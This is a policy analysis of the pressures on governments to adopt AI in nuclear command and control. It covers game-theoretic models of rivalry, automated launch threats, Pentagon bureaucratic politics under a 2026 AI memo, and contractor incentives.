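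Each government also has to guess what its rival expects of it, because the rival is making the same calculation. Public statements can therefore do harm even when they are not about nuclear weapons. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* reports that US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 memo on military AI that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes a passage calling the effort a race in which the United States must build on its lead, so a country that believes it is ahead can feel the pressure too. In a speech that month, Hegseth counted testing requirements among the barriers that the department would now treat as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient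 AI Development*.

All this concerned military AI in general. Scharre and Depp judge that nuclear uses are a low priority at the Pentagon, which suggests that the United States is more restrained in its nuclear forces than the memo implies. A planner in Beijing can't easily confirm that, and could reasonably put the chance of American restraint well below two thirds.

Game theorists call this pattern of payoffs a stag hunt, and better information could solve the problem. A state that is sure of its rival's restraint gets 4 by refraining and only 3 by adopting, so it has no reason to cheat. An agreement would therefore need to convince each side that the other is refraining, but it would not need penalties. Governments could brief each other on which nuclear functions they keep free of machine learning, which would go further than the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi on human control.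 Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states also tell each other which features of AI systems they find destabilising, and adapt their crisis hotlines. Openness would reassure a rival only if the state was in fact refraining.

### If adopting alone pays more

Now suppose that adopting alone is worth 5 instead of 3, which is more than the 4 from mutual restraint. The expected payoff from adopting becomes 5 × p + 2 × (1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Refraining still gives 4p, which would be higher only if p were greater than 2, and a probability can't exceed 1. Each state therefore does better by adopting, whatever it expects the other to do. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both states adopt and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by refraining.

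Transparency alone does not help here, because a state that knows its rival will refrain can gain a point by adopting. To deter this, an agreement would need to impose an average penalty of more than 1 point per violation. If inspectors caught only one violation in five, the penalty would have to exceed 5 points, the full difference between the best and worst outcomes. Fear of the rival's later response could serve as a penalty, since states deal with each other for decades, but only if the rival could detect the violation. Software leaves few outward signs, and governments are unlikely to show an enemy source code that might reveal a weakness.

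The prospects for an agreement therefore depend on what governments think they would gain by cheating. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes poor conditions for any agreement. New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus. But Perry World House considers AI one of the more promising subjects for new measures. Armed forces integrate AI slowly, so an agreement would not be out of date within months, and commercial testing standards are already partly public. These advantages would help two states that want reassurance much more than two states that each expect to gain by cheating.

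If conventional software does a task just as well, a state gains no technical advantage by adopting machine learning when its rival does not, so the first set of payoffs is more realistic. A government might still choose as if the second set applied, because it overrates the technology or expects some other kind of gain.

### Automation as a threat

Automating nuclear launch decisions could help a state coerce its rivals. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other has to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer might similarly make a threat more believable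 by giving up the ability to back down.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this on the British public and on members of parliament (MPs). All participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin vaguely warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read a version in which Putin explicitly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO does so. In the human-controlled version, Russia follows normal procedures. In the automated version, Russia's AI systems will launch nuclear weapons by themselves if its sensors detect such an attack, and British and American intelligence confirm that the system is on.

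The first survey, in September 2023, randomly assigned 800 members of the public to read one of the two explicit threats. The second, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, dropped a line that might have exaggerated the contrast between the threats by stating that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The third, in October 2024, used this milder wording with 117 MPs. Because there were so few MPs, each read both explicit threats, in random order.

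| Automated threat compared with human-controlled threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower; 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | No significant difference | About 9 percentage points lower |
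| Perceived risk of accidental launch | Over 13 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The result for MPs is mixed, and it matters most because they are closest to real decisions. Nine percentage points of 117 people is about ten MPs, and on the full seven-point scale of support for crossing the line, the difference was only 0.18 points. MPs were somewhat more willing to back down when the threat was automated, although they thought it no more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or found backing down easier to justify to voters.

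Most of the effect on MPs came from making the threat explicit. The human-controlled nuclear threat moved them by 0.39 points on the same scale compared with the vague warning, and the automated one moved them by 0.56. Putin could therefore have achieved about 70% of the effect without automation.

Random assignment and random ordering make it fairly safe to conclude that the wording caused these differences. But the surveys measured how people in one nuclear-armed country responded to a hypothetical threat from Russia. They did not measure how a cabinet would act in a crisis, or whether a government would want to build such a system. Participants were also told that the system existed and was switched on, whereas a real adversary would have to be persuaded of this. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the effects "meaningful but modest" and point out that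 a state might bluff. If the bluff worked, the state would gain the benefit without building anything.

An automatic threat would not require machine learning either. A fixed rule to launch when a radar detects a certain kind of aircraft would leave a leader just as little choice, and the government could describe it more clearly to the enemy. A government might still prefer to say that its threat relies on AI, because recent progress makes the claim sound plausible.

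Even so, the experiments suggest that a state might automate its nuclear forces to put pressure on a rival, regardless of how well the technology performs. Greater reliability might even weaken this motive, since fear of an accident puts more pressure on the other side to give way. The motive could turn the first set of payoffs into the second. Using automation this way would also have drawbacks, because the explicit threats made the public more willing to raise military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders would not automate a launch. They favour a treaty banning it, even though compliance might be impossible to verify, and suggest threatening sanctions against states caught building such systems.

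### Evidence that rivalry drives adoption

If rivalry were the main reason states adopt AI in their nuclear forces, adoption should follow news about rivals and slow down when a rival shows restraint. States should adopt it most in the functions where they think the rival is ahead, and the states that feel most vulnerable should go furthest. If domestic interests mattered more, purchases would follow budgets and the products on offer, and would continue whatever the rival did. Officials' statements can't show which matters more, because an agency that wants money for other reasons can also cite competition with China.

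Some evidence points to pressure from rivals. At a symposium in August 2026, STRATCOM's commander, Admiral Richard Correll, said that new technologies and a complex threat environment made decisions about the nuclear force more urgent. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports that he included AI integration in the modernisation under way. But his predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, had made the case for AI in November 2024 without mentioning a rival. Cotton joked that if STRATCOM could not use AI in its planning, it might as well move to a building with rotary phones. He wanted to give the president options in minutes instead of hours, which is an internal goal, though the joke also suggests a fear of looking old-fashioned.

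States' actions fit the rivalry explanation less well. Su and colleagues describe Pakistan developing missiles with several warheads, China building silos and layered warning sensors, and India negotiating for a Russian radar. These are responses to rivals, but they mostly use established technology. Although several states have explored AI for early warning, Su and colleagues found that AI had "not yet been directly associated" with efforts to make launch on warning possible. The Pentagon also gives nuclear uses of AI a low priority, which would be surprising if fear of Chinese nuclear AI were driving its decisions. However, states may feel this pressure but hold back out of caution about nuclear weapons, and secret programmes may look different.

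Launch automation is a clearer test, because the Soviet Union built Perimeter and the United States did not build an equivalent. Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on arms control, told ChinaTalk that Russia has such a system because it doesn't trust its people to carry out a launch order, not because it saw a "dead hand gap". The United States has more confidence in its chain of command, so automation would be worth much less to it. When McGuire proposed a pledge in 2021 not to let AI make nuclear decisions, Pentagon officials wondered why anyone would want AI to make them. Even in Russia, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical".

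McGuire's point about Russia applies to other states too, because each state's needs depend on its own forces. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, predicted that the more states feared losing the ability to retaliate, the riskier the automation they would accept. A country with a few vulnerable missiles close to its enemy might think a faster response is worth the danger. The United States has submarines at sea and more warning time, so it has much less to gain by copying such a country.

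The two-state example can include this difference. Suppose a state with secure forces gets 3 instead of 0 when it refrains alone, because it can retaliate whatever software its rival adopts. Refraining then gives it 4 × p + 3 × (1 − p), or 3 + p, which is always more than the 2 + p it gets from adopting. It should refrain even if it is certain that the rival will adopt. If the less secure state understands this, it can expect the secure state to refrain and has no reason to adopt either, provided that adopting alone is still worth only 3.

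China and Russia worry at least as much about American tools for finding their missiles as about the software in American command posts, so restraint in NC3 alone might not reassure them. American forces may also become less secure. McGuire doubts that large submarines can stay hidden over the next five to ten years. Pranay Vaddi, speaking on the same programme, thought the oceans were not close to becoming transparent enough to expose them, but that even a 10% increase in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its forces. A higher risk would be a good reason to make the forces harder to find or to spread them more widely, but it would justify machine learning in the command system only if the system had a task that simpler means could not do.

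## Bureaucratic politics inside defence ministries and nuclear commands

A government may buy AI for its nuclear forces even when it has nothing to fear from a rival's software, because the people who choose nuclear equipment want to protect their own careers and their organisations' budgets and missions. Political scientists call the bargaining among such organisations bureaucratic politics. It can lead a government to adopt machine learning for tasks that do not need it, or to reject machine learning that would help because it threatens an organisation's role.

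### Allison, Halperin and their critics

The political scientist Graham Allison made the idea famous in 1971 with *Essence of Decision*, a study of the Cuban missile crisis. Most accounts of the crisis treated each government as one person weighing the options and picking the best, and Allison offered two alternatives to this view.

In the organisational model, a government is a group of large bodies that mostly do what they have practised. Soviet troops in Cuba laid out their missile sites in the same pattern they used at home and did little to hide them, which helped American analysts recognise the sites from the air. These choices were poorly suited to a secret deployment, but they make sense if the units were following their usual procedures.

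In the bargaining model, policy results from arguments and compromises among top officials. Each sees a different part of the problem, partly because of the job they hold. The resulting policy may be one that none of them would have chosen alone.

Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon in the late 1960s, used this kind of bargaining to explain an American decision on missile defence. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara believed that the Soviet Union could defeat any defence of American cities by building more missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and influential members of Congress wanted one anyway. In a September 1967 speech, McNamara explained why a large system against the Soviet Union would not work and announced a small one against China. Two years later the Nixon administration decided to use much of the same technology to protect missile silos. The purpose had changed twice,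 but support for buying the equipment remained. An organisation that wants AI could look for a nuclear task for it in the same way.

Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond later criticised such theories for leaving out hierarchy. As Andrew Imbrie of Georgetown University explains in War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence Meets Bureaucratic Politics* (2019), the theories assumed that presidents have to bargain with subordinates who want different things and often know more. But a president appoints the cabinet and can dismiss its members. The theories also took disagreement as a sign of conflicting goals, but two officers can both want reliable warning and still disagree about whether a neural network would provide it. So when a command asks for AI, outsiders can't assume that it is after money, because its officers may believe that the technology works.

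### When the bargaining matters

Imbrie argues that bureaucratic politics matters under some conditions and not others, and he names four. It matters less in a crisis, when agencies defer to the president. It matters more when officials develop and carry out a policy than when a leader sets the agenda or picks an option. Career staff are more prone to it than political appointees. It also affects decisions about using force less than decisions about dividing scarce money.

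States choose nuclear software over years of peacetime, so offices in defence ministries and nuclear commands have plenty of influence over the choice, even if they have less in a crisis. By the time a president relies on the software in a crisis, there is no time to reconsider it. A planning tool that headquarters staff pick in 2026 could shape the options a president sees in 2032.

Leaders have already set the agenda for AI in general. Imbrie counted 20 national AI strategies by 2019. Agencies do the detailed work that remains, and they can frame the options to suit themselves, speed up a project or let it slow. Sometimes they pay no attention. Chris McGuire, the former official who proposed an American pledge on human control of nuclear decisions, told ChinaTalk that the pledge slipped into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because Pentagon officials "had bigger fish to fry".

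Career officers run the nuclear commands. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of STRATCOM, had served for over 39 years when he was nominated. But political appointees are behind the current push for AI, so Imbrie's third condition suggests a struggle between the two groups. Imbrie also says that few leaders understand machine learning, which gives specialists more say. But Pranay Vaddi, whose own field is nuclear policy, admitted on the same ChinaTalk programme that he could not keep up with McGuire on what AI can do there, and he thought the same was true of many of his colleagues. The people who understand a nuclear task and the people who understand machine learning often work in different offices, and neither group can easily judge alone whether the task needs the technology.

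The last condition separates the launch decision from almost everything else. Leaders take a personal interest in who may order a nuclear strike, but much less in how the Pentagon divides the NC3 budget. Offices will therefore have more influence over sensors, data links and planning software than over whether a machine may launch a missile. But Imbrie's conditions are rules of thumb, and this one is hard to apply because a routine purchase of warning software can affect what a leader later believes about an attack.

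### The order of January 2026

The Pentagon has been trying to adopt more AI for over a decade. CNAS (2020), a Washington research institute, traces the effort from the 2014 Third Offset Strategy to the department's first AI strategy in 2019, and lists institutional and cultural barriers among the biggest obstacles. The latest attempt is Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 memo, which aims to make the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, an "AI-first" force. It was the third strategy for accelerating AI in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026).

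Hegseth set up seven flagship projects. One develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Another, Project Grant, is meant to turn deterrence from "static postures and speculation" into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". That description is too vague to show whether the project involves nuclear forces. The public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but there is also a classified annex.

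The memo applies to STRATCOM and every other combatant command. Each had 30 days to appoint an officer to lead AI integration and to name at least three AI projects of its own to follow the flagship ones. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office then ranks these projects "by speed and impact" and reports on them monthly to the Deputy Secretary. In a speech that month, reported by Air University, Hegseth said that measures of deployment speed would become benchmarks for programmes across the department.

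### From an order to an unneeded system

A quota of three projects could by itself lead to unneeded adoption, but only in a small office. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office has ten problems, and that each independently has a one in five chance of being best solved with machine learning. The office then has about a 68% chance of finding fewer than three good candidates, in which case it must fill the quota with projects better done another way. With 50 problems, that chance falls to about 0.1%. A headquarters as large as STRATCOM can surely find three sensible projects among its planning, maintenance and paperwork.

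The way the department judges compliance is more of a concern. AI users are easy to count, and their number rose from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in a year, according to *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that by September the department's internal site for commercial AI models had over 2 million weekly users, out of some three million military and civilian staff. But the department had "mandated the use of" the site, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026), and had a task force embedding technical experts in units to speed up adoption. If staff have to use the site, the number of users is poor evidence that they need it.

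Hegseth directed that future funding for the AI efforts depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects the mission. Military exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomy are referred to the Pentagon's cost-assessment office, which can recommend moving their resources elsewhere. The manager of an exercise on nuclear communications, for instance, would have a reason to add an AI tool even if the exercise was meant to test radios.

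These incentives could easily lead a programme to add machine learning it does not need, or to describe ordinary automation as AI. The term "AI" is loosely defined, which would make relabelling simple. This is an inference from the incentives. No public evidence has emerged of a nuclear programme relabelling itself to win money, but the memo is less than a year old, so such evidence may not have had time to appear.

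Officials can lose sight of whether AI is needed at all. Hegseth asked staff to reinvent each existing procedure as if today's AI had been available when it was first designed. That exercise is useful, but it starts from the technology. The memo calls for evidence of effect on the mission and welcomes experiments that fail quickly, so managers have some grounds for dropping a useless tool. But they don't have to compare the tool with conventional software, extra staff or a change of procedure. A machine learning system could improve a planner's work and pass every test in the memo even if a good database would have helped just as much.

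Anyone in the Pentagon who wants to object to adopting AI is in a weak position. Hegseth lists testing and certification as barriers, and he created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law. The board cannot waive the call for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions, because Congress wrote it into an annual defence act. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, writes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that programme managers face both an unambiguous mandate to adopt AI at wartime speed and binding provisions in the 2026 defence act. Congressional auditors found that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Even if fully staffed, the office would mostly check whether a system was safe and lawful, not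 whether a simpler one would do.

However, Hegseth's measures may draw AI specialists away from the core of the nuclear system unless the board succeeds in shortening certification. A command that wants to rank highly for speed will choose something it can deploy in weeks, such as a tool for drafting staff papers, over an NC3 component that first needs certification.

Offices can also ignore orders. In 2021 the Pentagon told its components to keep catalogues of their data so that others could use it. Nearly five years later, Hegseth had to order them to hand over their current catalogues within 30 days, and he gave the AI office power to demand data from units that held it back. Leaders can command instead of bargaining, as Bendor and Hammond argued, but the department's components can take years to comply.

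### What Strategic Command's leaders have said and can do

General Anthony Cotton, who led STRATCOM before Correll, supported AI well before Hegseth's order. He told an intelligence conference in 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. He said it might help with problems such as an overwhelming flow of sensor data and cybersecurity threats. He was also more specific about the risks than most advocates inside the armed forces, calling for research into unexpected behaviour by AI models, errors that cascade from one model to another, and indirect ways AI might enter nuclear decisions.

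At the same event, Cotton said that STRATCOM was "exploring all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to modernise NC3. A year later, in written answers before taking command, Correll promised to "explore all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to keep the network reliable (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*). This looks like a stock phrase from the command's staff, as one would expect from Allison's organisational model, and it doesn't commit STRATCOM to anything in particular. Correll's answers on NC3 covered resilience, cybersecurity and the division of labour with the services, but never mentioned AI.

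By August 2026 he was listing AI integration among the tasks of modernisation. He may have been adjusting his language to match Hegseth's order or, equally, returning to Cotton's theme, and a few public remarks aren't enough to tell which.

A commander's enthusiasm also has limited effect, because STRATCOM does not buy most of the equipment. Its NC3 Enterprise Center writes requirements and engineering standards, and the services and defence agencies develop and pay for the systems. Correll told senators that the centre should not have even a limited power to acquire systems. He said that Air Force Global Strike Command alone accounts for 68% of the nuclear command and control systems. STRATCOM can ask for machine learning in a communications terminal, but the Air Force has to fund it and deal with the consequences. STRATCOM's planned alliance with companies and universities would give it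 more ideas to choose from but would not change this division of responsibility.

If the Air Force thought a STRATCOM request was useless, the two sides would first try to agree, according to Correll. If they couldn't, Correll could take the dispute to a senior council on leadership communications, and ultimately to the Deputy Secretary for a decision. The Deputy Secretary also receives the monthly rankings of AI projects, so a service arguing that a nuclear system needed no AI might have to persuade the person responsible for tracking how quickly the department adopts it.

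### Why nuclear organisations hold back

Officers who have to keep nuclear weapons both usable and secure have good reasons to prefer equipment they know. Vaddi describes decades of work to keep them that way, such as replacing sensitive explosives in warheads and retiring the liquid-fuelled missiles that made a 1980 accident in Arkansas possible. New parts put that record at risk until they are proven. Correll repeatedly told senators that there must be no gap between retiring an old system and fielding its replacement. Chris Adams, a manager at Northrop Grumman, had little commercial reason to urge caution, since his company sells the replacements, but he compared NC3 modernisation to gripping the next ring on a playground before letting go of the last one.

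Nuclear staff are also short of time. Vaddi recalls that they generally asked why they needed to discuss AI when weapons programmes were already late and over budget. This resistance involves no view about whether AI would work, so the same people might take more interest if those programmes recovered, or if money for AI became easier to get than money for anything else.

Self-interest can produce resistance as well. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has studied how military innovations spread, argues that adopting one takes money and the capacity to reorganise. A navy that can afford an aircraft carrier, for example, still has to train pilots, change how its fleets fight and promote a new kind of officer. War on the Rocks made the same point about AI in January 2020, reporting that research on military innovation consistently finds that organisational change and bureaucratic politics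 matter more than invention.

Horowitz distinguishes technologies that help an organisation do its present job from those that change the job. Software that sorts surveillance footage helps analysts and leaves their unit intact, while an automated battle-management system could take over what officers do. According to Imbrie, Horowitz's main example of resistance to technologies that change the job is the X-47B, an experimental Navy drone that landed on an aircraft carrier in 2013. The Navy never turned it into a regular programme with its own long-term funding, and pilots who fly from carriers had an obvious interest in that outcome.

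The case is not clear-cut. The Navy later ordered a different carrier drone, mainly to refuel other aircraft. It had a practical reason, since its fighters were spending many of their flights refuelling one another and a tanker drone would give their pilots more time to fight. This suggests that the Navy objected less to drones than to a drone that might replace pilots on combat missions.

Nuclear forces have similar loyalties. Software that assessed an attack or launched a missile on its own would displace the watch officers and crews whose judgement the system relies on, so they would have both safety and career reasons to oppose it. Software that summarises intelligence for them would not threaten their jobs. Internal resistance is therefore strongest against the most dangerous uses. A tool that looks harmless and threatens no one's job may meet hardly any opposition, even if no one needs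 it.

### The low priority of nuclear AI

In a 2026 interview with War on the Rocks, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judged that nuclear AI was a lower priority for the Pentagon than AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. American forces had recently used AI for intelligence and planning in the war with Iran. Scharre and Depp work outside government and may not know of secret programmes, but their judgement fits the nuclear staff's reluctance and Hegseth's preference for quick results.

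A June 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers offers another explanation, arguing that armed forces adopt AI to save money, time or staff, or to get better at something they do badly, and that fighting a nuclear war creates none of these pressures. Over 90% of military jobs are in support roles, such as medicine and logistics, where uses of AI have clear parallels in civilian work. In conventional combat, commanders need to find moving targets, strike them, check the damage and try again. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the Iran war. Nuclear planners usually choose large targets in advance and would not repeat this cycle for weeks.

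This is convincing for a missile silo, which doesn't move, but less so for a mobile launcher hidden in a forest. Vaddi explains that if the intelligence on the launcher's position is a little old, the United States might need two or three nuclear weapons to be sure of destroying it. Better tracking could reduce that number, or allow a conventional weapon to destroy the launcher instead. He expects cost to matter a great deal as the United States tries to deter two large nuclear powers without doubling its arsenal. Nuclear forces also have mechanics, clerks and guards, so the ordinary pressures to save time and staff apply to much of their work.

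Some insiders do see a military need for AI. McGuire calls it "profoundly wrong" to keep AI out of NC3 and expects it to be hugely beneficial for warning and detection. He would reserve only the decision to use nuclear weapons for people, at least at the start of a war. He and the AI Frontiers author agree about launch decisions, which both expect political leaders to keep. They disagree about everything that comes before a launch decision, which is also where Imbrie's conditions give the offices the most influence.

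There may be a more basic reason for AI to stay in administrative work. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, a 2023 article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that commercial AI succeeds because it works within supportive institutions, which may be absent in war. A nuclear base in peacetime has some of the same advantages as a business, including fixed procedures, steady record-keeping and supervisors who can correct mistakes. It would lose many of these once a nuclear war began.

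### Chinese and Russian institutions

Imbrie argues that China has these quarrels too, even though one party controls the state. The state-owned companies that supply most of its weapons behave like large bureaucracies, defending their budgets and turf, and in 2019 little technology passed between them and China's commercial firms. Xi Jinping set up a commission to force the two sectors to work together. Officials also withheld data from their superiors, and corruption and entrenched interests at the top of the army had kept money going to land forces that were less useful in an information age.

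Xi has since reorganised the armed forces. In 2024 he dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which he had created partly to apply AI to cyber and space operations. A newer Information Support Force is building a network that uses AI to combine data from units on land, at sea, in the air and in space. This central push for AI is comparable in scale to the Pentagon's, and Chinese companies that depend on state orders have a strong incentive to offer products that fit it. It is not publicly known whether they are adding unneeded AI to nuclear equipment.

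The best quantitative evidence suggests little military demand for AI in the launch decision. AI Frontiers cites a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests to industry by China's armed forces, none of which was for AI in nuclear decisions. However, the study covers only published requests, and the armed forces might never advertise such a sensitive project.

Under China's "Chairman Responsibility System", only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the party's leader, can order a nuclear launch. A system that could launch without his order would take power away from him, while tools that let Beijing monitor distant units or send them orders directly would give him more. Party control could therefore strengthen resistance to automatic launch but also create demand for AI in communications and supervision, even where ordinary links and inspectors worked well enough.

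Distrust within a state can also lead to more automation, if McGuire is right that Russia's leaders automated part of the launch chain because they did not trust their own people to carry out an order. The Russian leaders' fears may have been different, since Perimeter was meant for a war in which they were already dead and had no power left to protect. Outsiders know very little about how Russia's defence ministry, missile forces and manufacturers argue over newer kinds of AI.

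### Where to expect a push

For the United States, these pressures suggest a rough ordering of nuclear tasks. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

| Nuclear task | Push to adopt AI | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Office work and maintenance | Strong: quick to deploy and easy to count | Weak |
| Planning and preparing options | Strong: Cotton asked for it, and the Pentagon favours AI for planning | Weak to moderate: it assists planners and leaves them in charge |
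| NC3 cybersecurity | Strong: Congress has provided money, and the threat is growing | Weak to moderate |
| Combining early-warning data | Moderate: more data and harder targets | Strong: certification, and several organisations have to agree |
| Checking and sending launch orders | Weak | Strong |
| Deciding to launch | Very weak | Very strong: leaders, Congress and officers all oppose it |

Resistance to AI in early warning could keep out something useful. STRATCOM remains responsible for the integrity of the warning system, but US Space Command runs the sensors and the missile warning centre, and the services buy the equipment. Each can slow a change that the others want, which protects the system from fashionable but unreliable classifiers but would also delay good ones.

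Planning worries me-too buyers least and deserves more attention than it gets.

A manager who buys AI because everyone else is buying it is unlikely to face opposition over planning software, because it takes no mission from any service, needs no new satellite, and lets existing staff produce more. Yet its output can reach the president as a short list of options. Cotton wanted that list in minutes instead of hours. Conventional software that searched a well-kept set of prepared plans might also produce it that quickly, but few of the people involved would gain anything by checking whether it could.

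## How contractors and AI companies gain from adoption

If a headquarters has not checked whether ordinary software could produce its list of options, an AI vendor is unlikely to tell it. Vendors usually earn more from a large new system than from a small repair. This doesn't make them dishonest, and some of what they sell to nuclear organisations is useful. But a purchase goes through several stages, and at most of them someone who profits from machine learning can steer the choice towards it.

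### Before anyone bids

A purchase starts with a requirement, a document stating what the new system has to do. A requirement to halve false alarms lets companies propose a better filter, another sensor or a trained model, while a requirement to provide an AI-enabled alert tool rules out the filter and the sensor. STRATCOM's NC3 Enterprise Center writes much of the requirements for American nuclear command systems.

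The same centre runs the NC3 Innovation Alliance. The centre invited companies, universities, non-profit organisations and state or local governments to work with it on modernisation in a notice dated 4 March, U.S. Strategic Command's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA) Opportunity* (2026). Under such an agreement, a federal body and its partners share staff, equipment and ideas, but the government does not pay the partners. Members must be based in the United States and free of foreign ownership or control. The centre said it would check applicants' eligibility, but did not mention a merit-based competition in the notice.

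The notice lists six areas of interest, starting with the application of AI, quantum and other emerging technologies. The others include cybersecurity, communications networks and protection against electromagnetic pulse, so the alliance covers more than AI. But the AI entry starts with a technology to find uses for, while the entry on electromagnetic pulse starts with a threat. Although the notice does not commit anyone to buying anything, members will also learn what worries the people who write the requirements, and can later describe their products in those terms. The centre benefits too, because it learns what commercial technology can do before it sets requirements that cannot be met.

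Some companies that sell AI also publicly advise the armed forces on using it. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* offers the Department of War a "blueprint" for using AI agents, which Scale AI sells. In *Now that everyone uses artificial intelligence*, Johns quotes the company's founder, Alexandr Wang, telling a House subcommittee that the armed forces can use AI in "every single domain, every single function, and every single activity". Even if that is true, something cheaper might work as well in some of those areas, and an AI company has little reason to point this out.

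Retired officers advise sellers as well as buyers. They know which problems take up a command's staff time, and serving officers trust them. A company that takes on a retired officer as an adviser gains knowledge that could improve its product, and it also benefits from the officer's reputation. A respected former commander's recommendation may be right, but it can sound like independent judgement even when the commander has a tie to the seller.

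### The bid and the fee

Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, has launched a $100 million initiative to buy commercial technology. According to Kirtland Air Force Base's *AFGSC launches $100M initiative to accelerate commercial partnerships*, it should speed up purchases and bring in more small businesses. That gives the command more products to choose from, but no company will bid to provide some of the simplest remedies, such as shortening a checklist or adding a night shift. An office that looks for solutions only among bids will miss them.

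When development costs are hard to predict, the US government often repays the contractor's costs and adds a fee. Federal law forbids a fee that rises automatically with actual spending, because the contractor would then profit from every overrun. The two sides instead negotiate the fee in advance, and the estimated cost is an important starting point, so a bigger project still tends to bring a bigger fee.

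Suppose that a warning system has a fault, that either a software repair or a new AI platform would fix it equally well, and that the fee is 8% of the estimated cost. The figures are invented:

software repair: 8% × $20 million = $1.6 million

AI platform: 8% × $200 million = $16 million

The company earns $14.4 million more from the platform, and the government pays $194.4 million more for the same result. Even a company certain to win the repair contract would earn more on average by proposing the platform if it had more than a 10% chance of selling it.

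The platform also takes far more work than the repair. A company with ten such repairs waiting could earn the same $16 million for about the same effort, so the fee gives it little reason to oversell. A company is more tempted when its customer has only one fault to fix, which is more likely in nuclear command because there are so few customers.

A different contract can reverse the incentive. If the government offers a fixed $30 million to whoever halves the false alarms, by any method, a company keeps $10 million if it makes the $20 million repair and loses $170 million if it builds the $200 million platform. This contract depends on the buyer being able to count the errors, so it works for false alarms but would not work for missed attacks.

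AI companies that license existing models have a different incentive. They have already paid to train the model, so each new customer brings in revenue without another round of training. Salem (2026) reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards worth up to $200 million each for military uses of their models. These companies want many users, and so does the Pentagon, which now funds AI partly according to how much people use it.

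### What the buyer cannot see

An early-warning tool is close to what economists call a "credence good", a product whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. Years of correctly reporting no attack don't show that the tool would detect a real one. The problem is much smaller for maintenance software, because mechanics can check its predictions.

Secrecy makes it harder to judge an AI system. A government has good reason to hide test results that would show an enemy what its sensors miss, but this also keeps academics and competing companies from finding the faults. The seller knows which data went into the model, what its engineers left out and how many versions failed before the demonstration. Official test and review rules are meant to narrow the gap between what the seller and the government know. But to compare the AI with a simpler fix, someone would also have to pay to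 build and test that fix, and the seller of the AI has no reason to.

Maintenance can then be worth more than the sale. As missiles and sensors change, engineers have to collect new examples, retrain the model and test it again. If support costs 15% of the purchase price each year for ten years, the $200 million platform brings in another $300 million of work. An 8% fee on that work would be $24 million, compared with $2.4 million for supporting the repair at the same rates.

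Conventional software also needs maintenance, but another company can in principle read its rules and take over. A company taking over a trained model may also need the data and settings used to train it, which the original supplier may own. Economists use the term "lock-in" for cases where a customer stays with a supplier, even though something better is available, because leaving would cost too much.

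A renewed contract does not by itself show lock-in. ExecutiveBiz reports that Air, a company formerly called Govini, won $31 million to track the supply chain for American intercontinental missiles until June 2029, extending work that began in 2022. The Air Force may have extended the work because it liked the software or because replacing it would have been too much trouble.

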